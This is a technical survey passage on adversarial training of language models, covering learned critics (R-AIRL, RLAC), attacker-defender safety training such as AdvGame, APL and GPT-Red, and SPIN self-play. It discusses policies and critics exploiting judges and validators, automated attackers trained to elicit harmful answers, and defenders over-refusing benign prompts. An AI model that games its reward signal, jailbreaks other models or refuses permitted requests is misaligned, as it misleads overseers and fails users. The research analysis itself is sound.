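R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning) instead trains the critic more often than the policy. Its critic scores the tokens of a chain of reasoning. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue that with a single critic update per policy update, the critic falls behind and its rewards become noisy and easy to exploit. They first train the critic alone for 250 steps. During the 400 adversarial steps that follow, they update it three times for every policy update, on examples from a buffer of the last 50 batches.

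The reward for a token is log D − log(1 − D), which has no upper or lower limit. A single overconfident verdict could therefore dominate an update, and Fanconi and colleagues clip each token's reward to a fixed range to prevent this. They tested the clipping with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| Range of token rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
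| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| No limit | 58% |

The unclipped run did as well as the best clipped one, and the results show no trend across the clipping settings. Fanconi and colleagues call clipping a secondary design choice. They kept the buffer and the three critic updates in all of these runs and did not ablate either, so the faster critic is supported by the argument but not by an experiment.

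Two other choices mattered far more, and one was how often the critic gives a score. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8% accuracy on GSM8K when the critic gave a single score at the end of the reasoning, but 38.4% when it scored every token. In some runs with dense scores, the learned reward rose without any lasting gain in accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the policy's rewards noisy.

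The simplest way to label the critic's examples is to treat every expert solution as good and every policy solution as bad. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this gave 31% accuracy. R-AIRL also labels a policy solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's, so the critic can no longer succeed by recognising who wrote the text. This change alone raised accuracy to 56%, and the correlation between the critic's rewards and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

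On problems with a single right answer, comparing the final answer with the expert's is much the same check that a verifier makes, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of external verifiers. When they used such a check directly as the reward, without a learned critic, average accuracy was higher than R-AIRL's best in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The learned reward also has uses beyond training, such as picking the best of 16 solutions or locating the first mistake.

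### Why one design slows the critic and another speeds it up

When the critic updates slowly, the generator can keep exploiting its errors, but a critic that gets too far ahead gives the generator no training signal. Which problem is worse depends on the rest of the design.

| | VARL | GAPT | R-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 20 steps for the critic alone | One critic update per five policy updates, for 200 steps | 250 steps for the critic alone |
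| Later critic updates | Only below 80% accuracy | Only when the average adversarial reward exceeds 1.0 | Three per policy update |
| Reward from D | D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
| Old answers | A sample from the whole run | None | The last 50 batches |

The reward formula explains part of the difference. Suppose a strong critic gives one answer D = 0.01 and a worse one D = 0.001. In VARL and GAPT the two rewards differ by only 0.009. In R-AIRL they differ by 2.3, and GRPO then rescales the differences within each group. R-AIRL's policy can therefore keep learning from a critic that rejects all its answers, while in VARL and GAPT the critic's signal nearly disappears.

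The critics' tasks also differ in difficulty. Telling human text from a model's is often easy, so VARL's discriminator could soon do it almost perfectly. Both of the R-AIRL critic's classes include policy solutions, and it has to separate good reasoning from bad, which is hard enough that it may need the extra updates. The number of updates is also a crude measure of speed, because R-AIRL's critic has twice its policy's learning rate, while VARL's two models have the same one.

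In the xy game, changing how fast the critic learns relative to the generator never stops the cycle. If the generator takes steps of size a and the critic takes steps of size b, the quantity x²/a + y²/b grows by a factor of 1 + ab at every step. Making three critic updates per generator update is equivalent to tripling b, so the pair spirals outward faster.

Look-ahead steps can stop the spiral, and so can a rule like GAPT's. In this example, the critic updates only when the generator is winning, which here means that xy is negative, and the players start from x = y = 1 with steps of 0.1. The critic stays frozen until x drops below zero. Both players then move through about a quarter of a circle, until y crosses zero and the critic freezes again at y = −0.026. After that, x moves slowly back toward zero. After 445 steps in total, the pair is 0.026 from equilibrium, but without the rule it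 would be about 13 away.

The drift takes up 418 of those steps because the generator hardly moves when the critic is so close to zero. If y had landed on exactly zero, training would have stopped permanently with x still near −1. So a rule that freezes the critic can break a cycle, but it can also freeze the critic where it gives the generator little or no training signal.

### A critic that has to name the fault

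In RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), the critic doesn't score answers. *RLAC* (2025) addresses tasks in which a good answer must meet a very long list of requirements. Every claim in a biography should be true, for instance, and a program should work on every input. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct if the minimum of R over all requirements is 1, but nobody can check them all. RLAC leaves the choice of c to the critic:

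max over the generator, min over the critic, of E[R(a, c)].

The generator writes several answers to a prompt. The critic reads each one and names one likely fault, such as a false claim in a particular sentence or an input on which the program will fail. An external validator then checks whether that fault is real. If it is, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the scores are reversed. Direct Preference Optimization trains the generator to prefer answers that passed the check over answers that failed, and the critic to prefer confirmed faults over rejected ones.

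For biographies, the validator first checks that the disputed claim appears in the sentence, since the critic could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a false claim. It then checks the claim with FactScore, a tool that compares single facts against Wikipedia. For code, the validator runs both the generated program and a reference solution on the critic's input and compares the outputs.

As long as the validator is right, a failed test means there is a real fault, but a passed test means only that the critic did not find one. The generator can still be rewarded for errors that the critic misses, and if the critic stopped testing for some kind of error, that kind could return.

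On eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. FactTune-FS, an older method that checks every fact, reached 86.7% with 5.7 times as many checks (438,949 against 76,800). The saving in checks is better supported than the difference in accuracy, which is less than two standard errors even if every fact counts as independent, because the test set has only 50 people. On code, RLAC trained on 2,000 problems and ran about 192,000 tests, while a method that runs all the available tests used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million tests. RLAC's average over five families of benchmarks was slightly higher, at 53.2 against 52.3 from one starting model and 56.6 against 55.9 from the other.

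### The same game with a frozen critic

RLAC also trained generators against a frozen critic. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones. Accuracy on the HumanEval benchmark rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one, a gap of two problems out of 164. The fall in the frozen critic's detection rate is much better evidence than this gap that the generator had learned to get past it.

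On biographies, a 4-billion-parameter generator gave these results:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Trained critic, random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, partly because the generator made fewer claims. With the trained critic, the generator stated more correct facts than before training. When the validator gave random verdicts, the generator ended up slightly worse than with no training.

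During training, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic flagged as false were true. By the end, about 82.5% of all the generator's claims were true, so the frozen critic did hardly better than picking claims at random. After 16 rounds, about 60% of the claims that the trained critic flagged were true, so it could still find errors when fewer than one claim in five was false.

Neither experiment tests for cycling, since the researchers do not report running the final critic on answers from the first rounds.

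### A critic rewarded for helping

RLAC's critic is rewarded only when the generator fails. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the critic for helping the generator. The generator, called the actor, writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the actor revises it. A judge model then reads the instruction, draft, comment and revision together and gives a score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore. The score should be high only if the comment identified a real weakness, the actor followed the comment, and that aspect of the text improved.

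They want all three conditions because a strong actor may improve a draft while ignoring bad advice, and a weak actor may be unable to carry out good advice. In a preliminary experiment, comments from larger critics looked better to a judge but on average hardly improved the revisions. The revisions did improve when a larger actor was given the same comments.

For each draft, the critic writes several comments and learns from their scores with GRPO. The actor then learns by Direct Preference Optimization to prefer successful revisions over first drafts, and the two steps alternate. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way was more useful than an untrained one with 120 billion parameters. Training both models together worked better than keeping the trained critic fixed. The actor's score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72.

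The game is no longer zero-sum, since a better revision earns the critic a higher score and gives the actor a better example. This removes the opposed incentives that cause cycling. If both players in the xy game try to raise xy, each adds 0.1 times the other's value at every step. Then x − y shrinks by 10% a step and x + y grows by 10%, so the pair ends up moving outward along the line x = y instead of circling. This shared incentive is useful if higher scores mean better writing. But if the judge has a flaw, both players can learn to exploit it, and neither gains by exposing it. The judge does not learn during training, so the method again has the weakness of a frozen critic.

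Training doesn't reward the actor for planting easy mistakes in its drafts for the critic to find, because the draft is always the losing answer in the actor's training pairs. The critic is less constrained and could learn to suggest small changes that the actor makes reliably and the judge detects easily. The judge is supposed to check that each comment is important, but this check also depends on a model's opinion.

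### Validators that are themselves models

Several of the outside checks in these studies also depend on models. In VARL's story task, the "verifier" is Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which judges whether a generated story is better than a human one. After training on its verdicts alone, more than half of the generated stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. The discriminator counteracted this, but its inputs are descriptions written by the same Gemini model, so a story that misleads Gemini could pass both checks. Damani and colleagues partly guard against this by using a different model, GPT-5.5, for the final comparison.

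In RLAC's biography experiment, FactScore supplies both the training signal and the reported share of correct facts, so a false claim that FactScore misses raises both. FactTune-FS also trains on FactScore, so its comparison with RLAC is fair, but the study's third method trained on a general reward model and was at a disadvantage.

The code validator depends on reference solutions that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote. RLAC kept only solutions that did well on the dataset's own tests, with an accuracy of 99.7%. In one of the two experiments, the generator also started from this model. If the reference solution and the generated program contain the same mistake, their outputs match and the validator doesn't catch it.

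A critic can also exploit the reference solution, because it is rewarded whenever the two programs disagree, even on inputs the problem rules out or in rare cases where only the reference is wrong. Since the critic learns to look for unusual inputs, the 99.7% from ordinary tests may be too optimistic.

Even if that figure held for the critic's tests, the signal would get worse as the generator improved. If the reference is wrong on 0.3% of tests, independently of the generator, false alarms make up less than 1% of the reported faults when the generator fails 40% of the critic's tests, but 23% when it fails only 1%. The critic then earns a growing share of its reward from the validator's mistakes, and the generator learns to copy them.

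## Attacker and defender models trained together

In safety training, the adversary usually writes the prompts instead of judging the answers. One language model, the attacker, rewrites a request to draw out a bad answer, and a second, the defender, learns to answer well anyway. The defender is the generator here. The judge that scores its answers usually stays frozen, while the mix of prompts changes during training. Cycling would mean that the defender learns to resist one kind of prompt, loses that resistance while it trains on another, and then gives bad answers to the first kind again.

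### Two objectives that are not opposites

AdvGame, the method of Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains the two models at the same time. Each game starts from a seed query s of class c, either harmful or benign. The attacker ρ rewrites it as a prompt x, and the defender π writes an answer y without seeing the seed or its class. The attacker maximises

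E[R_att(c, s, x, y)] − β · KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ref),

and the defender maximises

E[R_def(c, s, x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policies are the two models before training, and β is 0.1.

The defender earns rewards for complying with benign requests and deflecting harmful ones. Deflecting means offering safe, related information instead of flatly refusing. The attacker earns the same rewards when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one.

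Swapping the rewards differs from a zero-sum game, in which the attacker would receive the defender's reward with the sign reversed. Suppose the seed is harmful and the defender answers in gibberish. Gibberish is a bad deflection, so a zero-sum attacker would get as much reward for it as for a detailed harmful answer, and gibberish is easier to provoke. With swapped rewards, the attacker gets almost nothing for gibberish because it doesn't comply with the request either. The two models are still rewarded for opposite things in any readable answer, so the swap doesn't remove the conflict that can cause cycling.

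A language model judges both players. For the defender, it compares two answers to the same prompt. For the attacker, it compares two prompts by the better of the defender's two answers to each. A prompt that keeps the seed's meaning automatically beats one that doesn't. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains each model on its winning and losing texts.

### What the ablations changed

Paulus and colleagues trained several variants of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender. The first three columns below give the share of harmful prompts from three public test sets that succeeded, so lower is better. Arena-Hard measures the quality of ordinary answers, and higher is better.

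| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| IPO, a squared-loss relative of DPO | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 64.4 |
| DPO, fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| DPO, answers judged one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| DPO, current models write the training texts | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
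| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |
| GRPO, moving averages write the training texts | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% | 56.4 |

The attacker in the fixed run learned only to produce the right format. Training against it still gave the defender 53 of the 61 points of improvement on WildJailbreak, so most of the gain didn't depend on an attacker that kept adapting.

Judging answers one at a time produced higher rewards on validation prompts but a less safe and less useful defender. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as the models exploiting the judge. They saw the same pattern in the rewards when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. The two sets of reward curves come from different judges, so their heights aren't comparable. The evidence for exploitation is that the defender did worse on outside tests, and they don't identify a particular exploit.

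Under GRPO, rewards fluctuated strongly and the defender's validation reward declined. But the GRPO run also differed from the DPO run in judging answers one at a time and training on text from the current models. With either of these changes, DPO did worse than GRPO on WildJailbreak. The table is therefore better evidence for AdvGame's method as a whole than for DPO over GRPO. On Llama 3.1, GRPO produced the lowest attack success on most of the tests, but its defender complied with only 45.6% of benign prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 69.9% for DPO and 98.8% before training.

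GRPO can also be stable in this setting. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it to train the same Qwen defender against an attacker already trained against a frozen model. They tested four variants with three random seeds each and call every run stable, meaning that the defender stayed helpful on benign requests. Its safety varied much more, with a standard deviation between seeds on WildJailbreak of 5.4 points for the full recipe and up to 16.9 for the variants. Paulus and colleagues give only one result per variant, so the 8 points they gained with a trained attacker could be due to chance. The 41 points they lost without moving averages are much harder to explain by chance.

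### Slowing the opponent

AdvGame keeps a moving average of each model's weights. The averaged models write the prompts and answers, the judge ranks them, and the current models learn from the rankings. Each average then moves a little towards its current model, so each model trains against a slower-changing version of the other.

Paulus and colleagues set the "decay rate" to 0.95. Their printed formula multiplies the newest weights by that number, which would leave almost no lag. A decay rate of 0.95 usually means that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, and that reading fits the large effect in the table better. On that reading, 5% of a sudden change in the attacker reaches the defender after one step, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

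They suggest that training on the current models' texts makes each side overfit to the other's latest changes. But slowing the opponent doesn't stop a cycle by itself. In the xy game with steps of 0.1, if each player responds to a 95% moving average of the other, the pair takes about 132 steps to circle the equilibrium instead of 63, but its distance from equilibrium grows by 2.9% a step instead of 0.5%. The distance grows faster because each player is reacting to where its opponent was earlier in the cycle.

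Part of AdvGame's improvement must then come from something the xy game lacks. The KL penalty pulls both models back towards fixed references, which can damp a spiral. Averaging also smooths out noise from small batches. AdvGame returns the averaged models as its final models, so the run without averaging probably differed both in which defender was tested and in which models generated the training texts.

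With GRPO, the averages made every safety score worse, which complicates the explanation further. DPO can learn from another model's texts, while GRPO is designed for texts from the current policy. The averages replace both the opponent's texts and the player's own, so a run that slowed only the opponent would show which change matters.

### Alternating in rounds

Adversarial Preference Learning (APL) updates the two models in turn. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, start from a dataset in which each prompt has a good and a bad answer. In each round they sample 1,024 prompts, and the attacker writes eight variants of each. The reward for a variant x′ is

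log [π_def(bad | x′) / π_def(good | x′)] − α · log [π_ref(bad | x′) / π_ref(good | x′)].

The first term is high when the defender assigns a higher probability to the bad answer than to the good one. The second subtracts part of the same quantity for the original model, which favours weaknesses that the original didn't have. The attacker learns by DPO to prefer its best variant to its worst. The defender then learns to prefer the good answer to the bad one when it is given the best variant.

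No judge takes part in training, so neither model can exploit one. But the reward covers only two stored answers, and an attacker can raise the reward by making the bad answer more probable, even if the defender would never write either answer.

Wang and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral defender across training rounds on four standard attack tests. Attack success fell further with APL than with ordinary DPO or with a fixed attacker. For plain harmful requests, APL cut the success rate from 56.25% to 11.25%, while training with a fixed attacker cut it to 31.25%. On the hardest test, APL cut it from 67.50% to 41.25%, and training with a fixed attacker cut it to 55.00%. The gains were small on Llama 3, which had already had safety training.

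Part of the improvement may come from the defender refusing more often. It wrongly refused 40.9% of a set of benign prompts after APL, compared with 20.0% before training and 31.6% with the fixed attacker. The tests over the rounds came from outside the game, so they show that overall safety rose but not whether a prompt from the first round's attacker would have worked again in the last round.

*MAGIC* (2026) similarly alternates between the models, using GRPO to train one while freezing the other. How long each turn lasts may not matter much. Average attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% when Bullwinkel and colleagues switched models every ten steps and 22.9% when they switched every step.

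### Whether old attacks come back

Paulus and colleagues derive a unique equilibrium for an idealised AdvGame in which the defender has access to the seed behind each prompt and can set its answer to each prompt separately. The best answer to a prompt then doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so a defender that retained everything it had learned would gain nothing by abandoning a good answer.

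Real defenders meet neither condition. Their answers to different prompts depend on the same parameters, so training on one kind of prompt can undo what they learned from another. They also see only the prompt. Suppose the attacker writes harmful requests in one style and benign ones in another, and the defender can tell them apart only by style. The defender learns to deflect the first style, the attacker swaps the two, and the defender has to reverse its rule. This cycle could continue forever even if the defender remembered every earlier prompt, because the same style now requires a different answer.

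Fluctuating rewards don't show that either kind of cycle occurred. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs, the rewards rose and fell as the models adapted to each other, then converged after around 500 steps. Their ablations stopped at 300 steps, so the stability they report there covers only part of such a run.

In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a smaller defender together on tasks where the defender must keep to its higher-priority instructions. They also tested saved models against each other. The attacker's success rate dipped repeatedly, and the researchers matched the dips to moments when the defender had learned to resist one strategy and the attacker moved on to a new one. The reward curve alone would look much like cycling.

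They then tested attackers from different points in the run against earlier and later defenders. Early attackers were poor, and later ones were almost always better against every defender. This cross-play test, described earlier for GANs, shows that the attacker improved, but it is weaker evidence about whether the defender forgot anything. A late attacker that kept its old strategies and added new ones would beat every defender, including one that had forgotten how to resist the old strategies. Average robustness on separate tests rose roughly steadily, which makes large-scale forgetting unlikely in that run, but a single old weakness could still have returned.

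Neither Paulus and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report testing a defender against earlier attackers. AdvGame's GRPO curves are evidence of instability, but without such a test there is no evidence on whether old attacks returned.

### Attacks that narrow

The data show attackers narrowing their range of attacks much more clearly than they show cycling. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request. Of two methods for keeping its word choice varied, one helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. Wallace and colleagues often saw the same narrowing when they trained an attacker against a single defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses created an incentive for varied attacks.

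*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It trains one model to play both roles, and the model's attacks stay more diverse than those of an attacker trained alone. But they are diverse in wording and meaning, and Yu, Wen and colleagues point out in *DACE* (2026) that an attacker can vary its wording while reusing one strategy. They sort attacks into 120 cells, by 12 risk categories and 10 styles, and measure diversity as the entropy of this distribution divided by its maximum, log 120. An attacker that spread its attempts evenly over five cells would score only 0.34, however varied its sentences.

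Narrow attacks leave the defender untrained against other kinds, and a mismatch in strength can leave it with little or nothing to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start from scratch, the defender deflects nearly every attack, so its safety reward barely varies. The attacker can instead be too strong in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), where it builds tasks for a defender that uses tools. The attacker gets the highest reward for a task on which every attempt by the defender fails completely, but such a task gives the defender no GRPO signal.

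*AgentSafeEvo* therefore gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's rewards vary. But the weight multiplies the attacker's advantage, so it can further discourage the tasks it is meant to promote. Suppose one seed produces two tasks, and the defender fails every attempt at the first but fully succeeds in half its attempts at the second. The attacker's advantages are +1 and −1. A weighting strength of 0.5 changes them to +0.5 and −1.5, so the update still reinforces the first task and discourages the second, more instructive task even more. The weights are more useful for choosing among several tasks that all have above-average attack rewards. The method still improved both attack and defence in the paper's experiments.

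### Keeping a pool of past attacks

To measure forgetting, Yu and colleagues take the attacks that succeeded at step t₀ and replay them at a later step t. Their statistic F(t₀, t) is the average change in the attacks' success rate. But if an attack succeeds 90% of the time at step 100, 10% at step 200 and 90% again at step 300, then F(100, 300) is zero, even though the defender has lost all the resistance it had gained by step 200. Comparing the success rate at step 300 with the lowest rate since step 100 would reveal the loss.

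The training method DACE keeps successful attacks in a pool and mixes some of them into the defender's training. An attack with s successes and f failures has an estimated threat of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). Both counts shrink by 10% every round, so older results have less influence. DACE draws a random value from the distribution around each estimate and replays the attacks with the highest draws, so attacks with uncertain estimates are sometimes replayed too.

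An attack leaves the pool when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If it fails one replay in each of the next two rounds, its estimate falls to 0.49 and then 0.38, and it leaves the pool. The defender may then stop practising against an attack soon after learning to resist it. The attack can return only if the attacker finds it again and it succeeds again. Yu and colleagues report that DACE, which also rewards the attacker for rare strategies, makes the defender more robust to unfamiliar attacks.

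*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also stores prompts on which the defender failed, but when sampling it favours those with low rewards and those it has rarely replayed. OpenAI trained its full-scale attacker against a pool of its own past models, up to GPT-5.5, which stops the attacker from specialising in the newest defender. A defender needs the opposite arrangement, with saved attackers that can write new prompts against its current weaknesses. Such attackers can show whether the defender resists a strategy, as well as the single old attack that a stored prompt tests.

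## Self-play fine-tuning, where the opponent is the previous model

In self-play fine-tuning, the opponent is also a saved model, but only one round old. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, called SPIN, to get more out of a fixed set of human-written answers. In each round, the current model answers every prompt in the set. A copy of the current model then learns to prefer the human answers to the generated ones, and becomes the opponent for the next round. SODA, the alternative to GAD, later did much the same with a teacher's answers, but for only one round.

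### A critic made from two models

SPIN has no separate critic. If πₜ is the previous model and π the one in training, the score of an answer y is

s(y) = λ log(π(y) / πₜ(y)).

An answer scores well if the new model is more likely to write it than the old one was. With y for the human answer and y′ for the generated one, training minimises

L(π) = E[log(1 + exp(s(y′) − s(y)))].

GAD trains its discriminator with the same loss. In self-play fine-tuning, however, the model can raise an answer's score only by becoming more likely to write it, so one update trains both the critic and the generator.

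At the start of each round, π equals πₜ and every score is zero. Earlier critics therefore affect a new critic only through what training has already built into the model. As in RARO, generated answers are never compared with each other, so the preferences can't form a loop.

### Why training should stop at the human distribution

Let h(y) be the probability that a human writes answer y, and suppose πₜ already equals h. Then a pair with A as the human answer and B as the generated one is exactly as common as the reverse. If a new model scores A above B by d, it gains on the first kind of pair and loses on the second, and the average loss is

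½ log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + ½ log(1 + eᵈ).

This is never below log 2, its value at d = 0, so no change to the model lowers the expected loss. Chen and colleagues also prove a converse, that if πₜ differs from h, then for a small enough λ the human distribution has a lower loss than the previous model, so training can still lower the loss.

The formula for GAD's ideal discriminator gives the size of the step. The ideal score is log(h(y)/πₜ(y)) plus a constant, and setting s(y) equal to it yields

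πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · (h(y)/πₜ(y))^(1/λ).

Chen and colleagues derive this update and take it as confirmation that SPIN converges. But each round multiplies the logarithm of the model's error, log(πₜ/h), by 1 − 1/λ, apart from a constant. The error shrinks only if λ is above 0.5. Suppose humans give answer A half the time and the model starts at 40%:

| λ | Multiplier per round | Share of A after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
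|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 44.9%, 47.5%, 48.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 60%, 40%, 60% |
| 0.1 | −9 | 97.5%, 0%, 100% |

SPIN's first three rounds used λ = 0.1. Each round makes only two passes through the data at a low learning rate and stops far short of the ideal update, so real runs don't swing like the last row. SPIN's stability therefore depends on stopping early as well as on the fixed point.

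### What happens close to the fixed point

When generated answers become hard to tell from human ones, the individual pairs don't lose their force. All scores start a round at zero, so every pair pushes the model in the direction

(λ/2) · ∇[log π(y) − log π(y′)],

however good the generated answer is. What disappears is the average, because some pairs favour A over B and others favour B over A. With a limited number of pairs these pushes don't cancel exactly, and the model follows the noise that remains.

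Each prompt also has only one human answer, so the loss on that prompt keeps falling however large the ratio of π(y) to π(y′) becomes. At λ = 0.1, that ratio has to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million, before the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.12.

Rare answers can cause large updates even when the two distributions look alike. Suppose humans give a certain answer once in 1,000 times and the model gives it once in 10 million. The answer appears in only 0.1% of pairs, but its ideal score is log 10,000, or about 9.2. At λ = 0.1, the ideal update multiplies the answer's weight by 10⁴⁰ before normalisation.

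*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains SPIN's instability differently. It argues that if the generated answer is identical to the human one, the two scores are equal for any model, so the loss is constant and every model is optimal. That is correct for identical answers, but the gradient is then also zero, so the model doesn't change. Even two models with the same distribution usually write different answers, and for those the loss still has a minimum.

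When humans and the previous model both choose A and B equally often, training the new model to choose A 80% of the time raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.805 at λ = 1, but only to 0.694 at λ = 0.1. At the smaller λ, the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so it does little to keep the model there.

*SPACE* has more direct evidence for another weakness. SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it can fall while the model becomes less likely to write either answer. In SPIN's first round, the scores of human answers did fall, and those of generated answers fell faster. SPACE, the method the paper proposes, instead classifies each answer separately as human or generated:

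−E[log σ(s(y)) + log σ(−s(y′))], with s(y) = log(π(y)/πₜ(y)).

Lowering the score of a human answer now raises the loss. The formula also has no λ, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1. At that value, the ideal update reaches the human distribution in one round without overshooting. Some of SPACE's advantage could come from this change of scale.

### The same game as adversarial imitation learning

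RARO's contest, between a policy that copies an expert and a critic that tries to tell the two apart, is an example of adversarial imitation learning. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that SPIN is a case of it. The general problem is

max over r, min over π, of E[r(human answer)] − E[r(model answer)] − ψ(r),

where ψ penalises extreme rewards. One can solve it in alternating steps. First, fit a reward rₖ that separates human answers from those of the current model πₖ. Then find the model that maximises E[rₖ] − β · KL(π ‖ πₖ). The second step has the same exact solution as in RARO's derivation, with πₖ as the reference policy. Solving it for the reward gives rₖ(y) = β log(πₖ₊₁(y)/πₖ(y)) plus a constant, which is SPIN's score with β in place of λ. SPIN writes the reward in terms of the next model and so merges the two steps.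 The choice of loss and ψ determines which distance between model and human answers the game minimises. SPIN's logistic loss corresponds to the KL divergence. The same framework covers some self-play methods that use a preference judge.

Li and colleagues prove that after K rounds with rewards between −R and R, the duality gap is at most of order

(D + B) · R² / √K,

where D and B measure how far the policies and rewards can lie from the best ones. At this rate, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, while their main experiments run for three. The theorem also assumes a linear loss and bounded rewards, whereas SPIN has a logistic loss and sets no bound. It covers the average iterate, and they acknowledge that developers use the last one.

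A separate lemma does apply to the last iterate of logistic SPIN. If β is at least 1 and each round reaches its ideal solution, the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model falls each round to at most 1 − 1/β times its previous value. SPIN usually uses β = 0.1, which is outside that range.

### Bounding the reward

Because a smaller R gives a tighter bound, Li and colleagues propose SPIF, which penalises squared rewards. Its ideal reward,

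r(y) = (1/c) · (h(y) − πₖ(y)) / (h(y) + πₖ(y)),

always lies between −1/c and 1/c. With their setting of c = 2, the rare answer from the earlier example earns just under 0.5 instead of 9.2. In training, SPIF pulls β log(π/πₖ) towards 0.5 for human answers and towards −0.5 for generated ones. An extra term, (ζ/2) · E[(log(π/πₖ))²], keeps the new model close to the old one.

A bounded reward can still allow a large update. Li and colleagues list β = 0.001, so a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a log ratio of 500. At the listed ζ = 0.001, the extra term limits the update by cutting the largest ideal log ratio to about 1. Near the human distribution, the ideal update then halves the error each round; without the term, it would multiply the error by about −249. Yet removing the term lowered the average benchmark score only from 66.7 to 66.0 after three rounds, which again suggests that real training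 stops long before the ideal update.

The paper's evidence for stability includes two sets of training curves. In the first, SPIF's rewards are far smaller than SPIN's. But the reward is β times the log ratio, and SPIN's recommended β is 100 times SPIF's, so the same change in the model produces a much larger reward under SPIN.

The second set shows the size of the gradient, which started near 10,000 under SPIN and fell quickly to about 0.0001, but stayed between 10 and 100 under SPIF. A logistic loss has almost no gradient once the model has separated its training pairs by a wide margin. SPIN's model may therefore have just finished fitting its data, and the curve does not show it moving back and forth.

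### Plateau, decline and oscillation over the rounds

Scores on outside benchmarks are better evidence. In a plateau, gains shrink towards zero and the score stays near its peak. In a decline, the score falls from its peak and doesn't recover. In an oscillation, it repeatedly reverses direction by more than the measurement noise. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gives examples of all three, although the first row comes from a different starting model.

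| Method and experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Chen and colleagues | 26.8% | 35.1% | 35.8% | 38.1% | 39.0% | – |
| SPIN, in *SPACE* | 37.7% | 38.3% | 32.9% | 40.3% | 34.9% | 34.7% |
| Self-play with SimPO, in *SPACE* | 37.7% | 39.7% | 41.5% | 37.1% | 35.2% | 34.4% |
| SPACE | 37.7% | 41.3% | 45.4% | 45.6% | 45.8% | 46.0% |

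The first row approaches a plateau, and so does the average over six benchmarks, which rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and finally 63.2. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model had reached its limit. However, they cut the learning rate to a fifth from round 3 and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 in round 4. At λ = 5, even an ideal update removes only a fifth of the remaining error, so part of the plateau comes from slowing the training down. (The target answers in this experiment weren't human either. They came from UltraChat, whose dialogues OpenAI's models generated.)

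*SPACE* says its SPIN run declined after peaking in round 3. The run's GSM8K score looks more like an oscillation, since it fell 5.4 points, rose 7.4 and then fell 5.4 again. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of a difference between two rounds is about 1.9 points, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain these changes. But the scores cover little more than one full period, and the average over all ten benchmarks stayed between 47.8 and 49.3. The run with SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model, shows a clearer decline.

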